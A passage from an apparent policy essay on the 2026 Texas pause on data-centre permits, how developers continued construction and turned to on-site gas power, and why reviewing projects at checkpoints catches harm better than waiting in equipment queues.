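The evidence that the permit pause corrected anything is weaker. Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott Ordered a Pause* (2026) reports that two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, including 11 approvals of stormwater coverage. The governor's office replied that the pause covered approving permits, not processing them, and that TCEQ had approved none. TCEQ later said it had suspended the permits in question, and it shut down its automated filing system.

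Construction also continued at six or more of 14 projects that the Houston Chronicle checked against state records and satellite images, according to an excerpt in Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. Some developers used permits that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) hadn't suspended, and others had no active permit. The operators say they followed TCEQ's orders, and some say the agency had allowed them to continue.

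Mesa (2026) recounts in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that Abbott lost the 3 November election to Hinojosa, who had predicted he would lift the pause straight afterwards. Ten days after the election, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. TCEQ was issuing permits again by 16 November, more than three weeks before ERCOT's audit findings were due, so the findings would come too late to influence those permits.

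The grid pause gave developers a reason to generate their own electricity, but many had already chosen to. Texas data centres now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas plants, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. TCEQ approved about 5 GW of that in the week it resumed, so roughly 21 GW was approved earlier. Nexus, for example, received its first permit in June 2025, more than a year before the pause.

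The burst of approvals in November also came at least partly from older applications. The largest was for a 2.6 GW plant to power an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County. Before the permit pause, TCEQ had expected to approve it on 15 December, so the permit arrived almost four weeks early. The permits alone don't show whether the grid pause pushed more developers off the grid, but comparing the number of applications for on-site power before and after 3 August would. Most of the plants may never open, and in mid-November only about 3 GW was running or under construction.

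Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on approvals until the legislature passes new laws, but she doesn't take office until 19 January 2027 and says she can't stop data centres that already have permits. Cleanview estimates that TCEQ could approve another 4 to 8 GW of on-site gas before she takes office. La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa* reports that companies are hurrying to get approvals before then. By announcing the moratorium in advance, she has given them a reason to commit sooner.

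### Repairs and alternatives also wait

When a large transformer fails, the utility joins the same queue as a new data centre. If it has no spare, it may have to wait more than two years for a replacement or keep running an ageing unit it would rather retire. Long lead times can delay the equipment that would make a harmful plant safer, as well as the plant itself.

Whether slow construction reduces harm depends largely on when people notice the problem. Suppose a plant takes 24 months to build, and filters that would stop its pollution take 18 months to arrive. If neighbours notice the pollution 3 months after the plant opens and the owner orders filters at once, the neighbours breathe it for 21 months. If both lead times were halved, they would breathe it for 12 months.

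But if an engineer spots the problem in the plans 12 months after construction begins, the slow build leaves a year to respond. With the shorter lead times, the plant would open the day the engineer spotted it. Slow construction therefore helps most with harms that people can predict from plans, and it prolongs harms that they don't foresee.

Slow construction can also delay safer alternatives. The data centre near Brownsville has a permit for 35 temporary turbines, which eight permanent ones would eventually replace. If the permanent turbines are cleaner, each month spent waiting for the manufacturer to deliver them adds a month of extra pollution. A wind farm that could replace a gas plant may also wait years for a grid connection.

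The Texas pause had a similar side effect. Gibson Dunn reports that it delayed ERCOT's long-term forecast of electricity demand, which influences what grid equipment gets built. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, adds that officials thought the pause could also affect the grid reliability assessment. The delay may make the forecast more accurate, since it will include only verified projects, but planners have less time to act on it.

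### Pressure to remove delays

Governments have strong reasons to shorten these waits. Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed a law in 2015 giving large data centres a 20-year tax break, and in November 2025 he appeared with Google executives to announce a $40 billion investment. A state that pauses alone may also lose projects to its neighbours. Voters pushed against faster construction in 2026, but the permit pause lasted only eight weeks.

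Competition between countries could add much more pressure. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. They suggest that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. They also discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth, and whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial one.

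An economy that grows 2.3 percent a year takes about 30 years to double, so the comparison is reasonable if technology advances in step with output. But a country with twice as many factories may not have better designs, since it could be making more of the same products. A government could still act on the 30-year figure without being sure of it. If it fears falling behind, it may treat public hearings as a security risk, and each safeguard it drops gives its rivals a reason to drop theirs.

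AI companies and governments are spending heavily to shorten lead times, which weakens the case for relying on present ones to leave time to correct harm. Those with the most to gain from speed will often be the first to shorten them.

### Queues and checkpoints

A queue for electrical transformers delays hospitals and harmful factories alike. It protects people only by accident, because nobody reviews the projects while they wait, and it ends once manufacturers build enough capacity. At a checkpoint, by contrast, someone with the legal power to stop a project must decide whether it may continue.

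Suppose 5 of 100 proposed plants would do serious harm. A 30-month equipment queue delays all 100, for a total of 3,000 project-months, and stops none of them. A 3-month review of each plant adds 300 project-months of delay. If the review catches four of the five harmful plants, it does far more good with a tenth of the delay, though reviewers will also mistakenly refuse some harmless plants.

A checkpoint works best before the owner has spent much money, and it has to cover every route to the same result. When Texas paused only grid approvals, developers could still apply for on-site gas plants. TechRadar describes a letter in which the NAACP warned Abbott that the state's measures were still too focused on the grid. Developers could use on-site power to avoid the pause for seven weeks, until Abbott extended it to environmental permits.

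Texas began creating more lasting checkpoints before either pause. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) traces most of the state's recent policies on large users to a law the legislature passed in 2025. Under that law, staff at the electricity regulator have proposed a standard connection contract that would require data on water and energy use, allow audits, and let ERCOT reassign a customer's grid capacity in some circumstances. The public can comment until 14 December 2026.

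Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that a majority of state senators back a bill that would add rules on cooling, water reporting and tax breaks from 1 September 2027. A data centre that broke ground in mid-November 2026 and matched Colossus 2's pace would be running its first chips in July 2027, before those rules would take effect.

Deposit rules that discourage speculative applications can also give a developer who discovers a serious problem late another reason to continue. Under draft Texas rules, a large electricity user that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20 percent of the rest of its per-megawatt deposit. The regulator may allow larger refunds. It could also offer them specifically to developers who withdraw because of newly discovered harm, but it would then have to check their reasons.

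Reviewing large projects in stages would limit how much money the owner has at risk when evidence of harm arrives. If officials approved a ten-building campus two buildings at a time, the owner would have committed about a fifth of the construction cost when the first measurements of noise, water use and air pollution came in. The remaining buildings would open later, and the owner might pay more to keep crews available between stages. Vantage, the developer of the OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, avoided both by building all ten buildings at once, while its on-site power plant still had a permit for less than half the electricity they would need.
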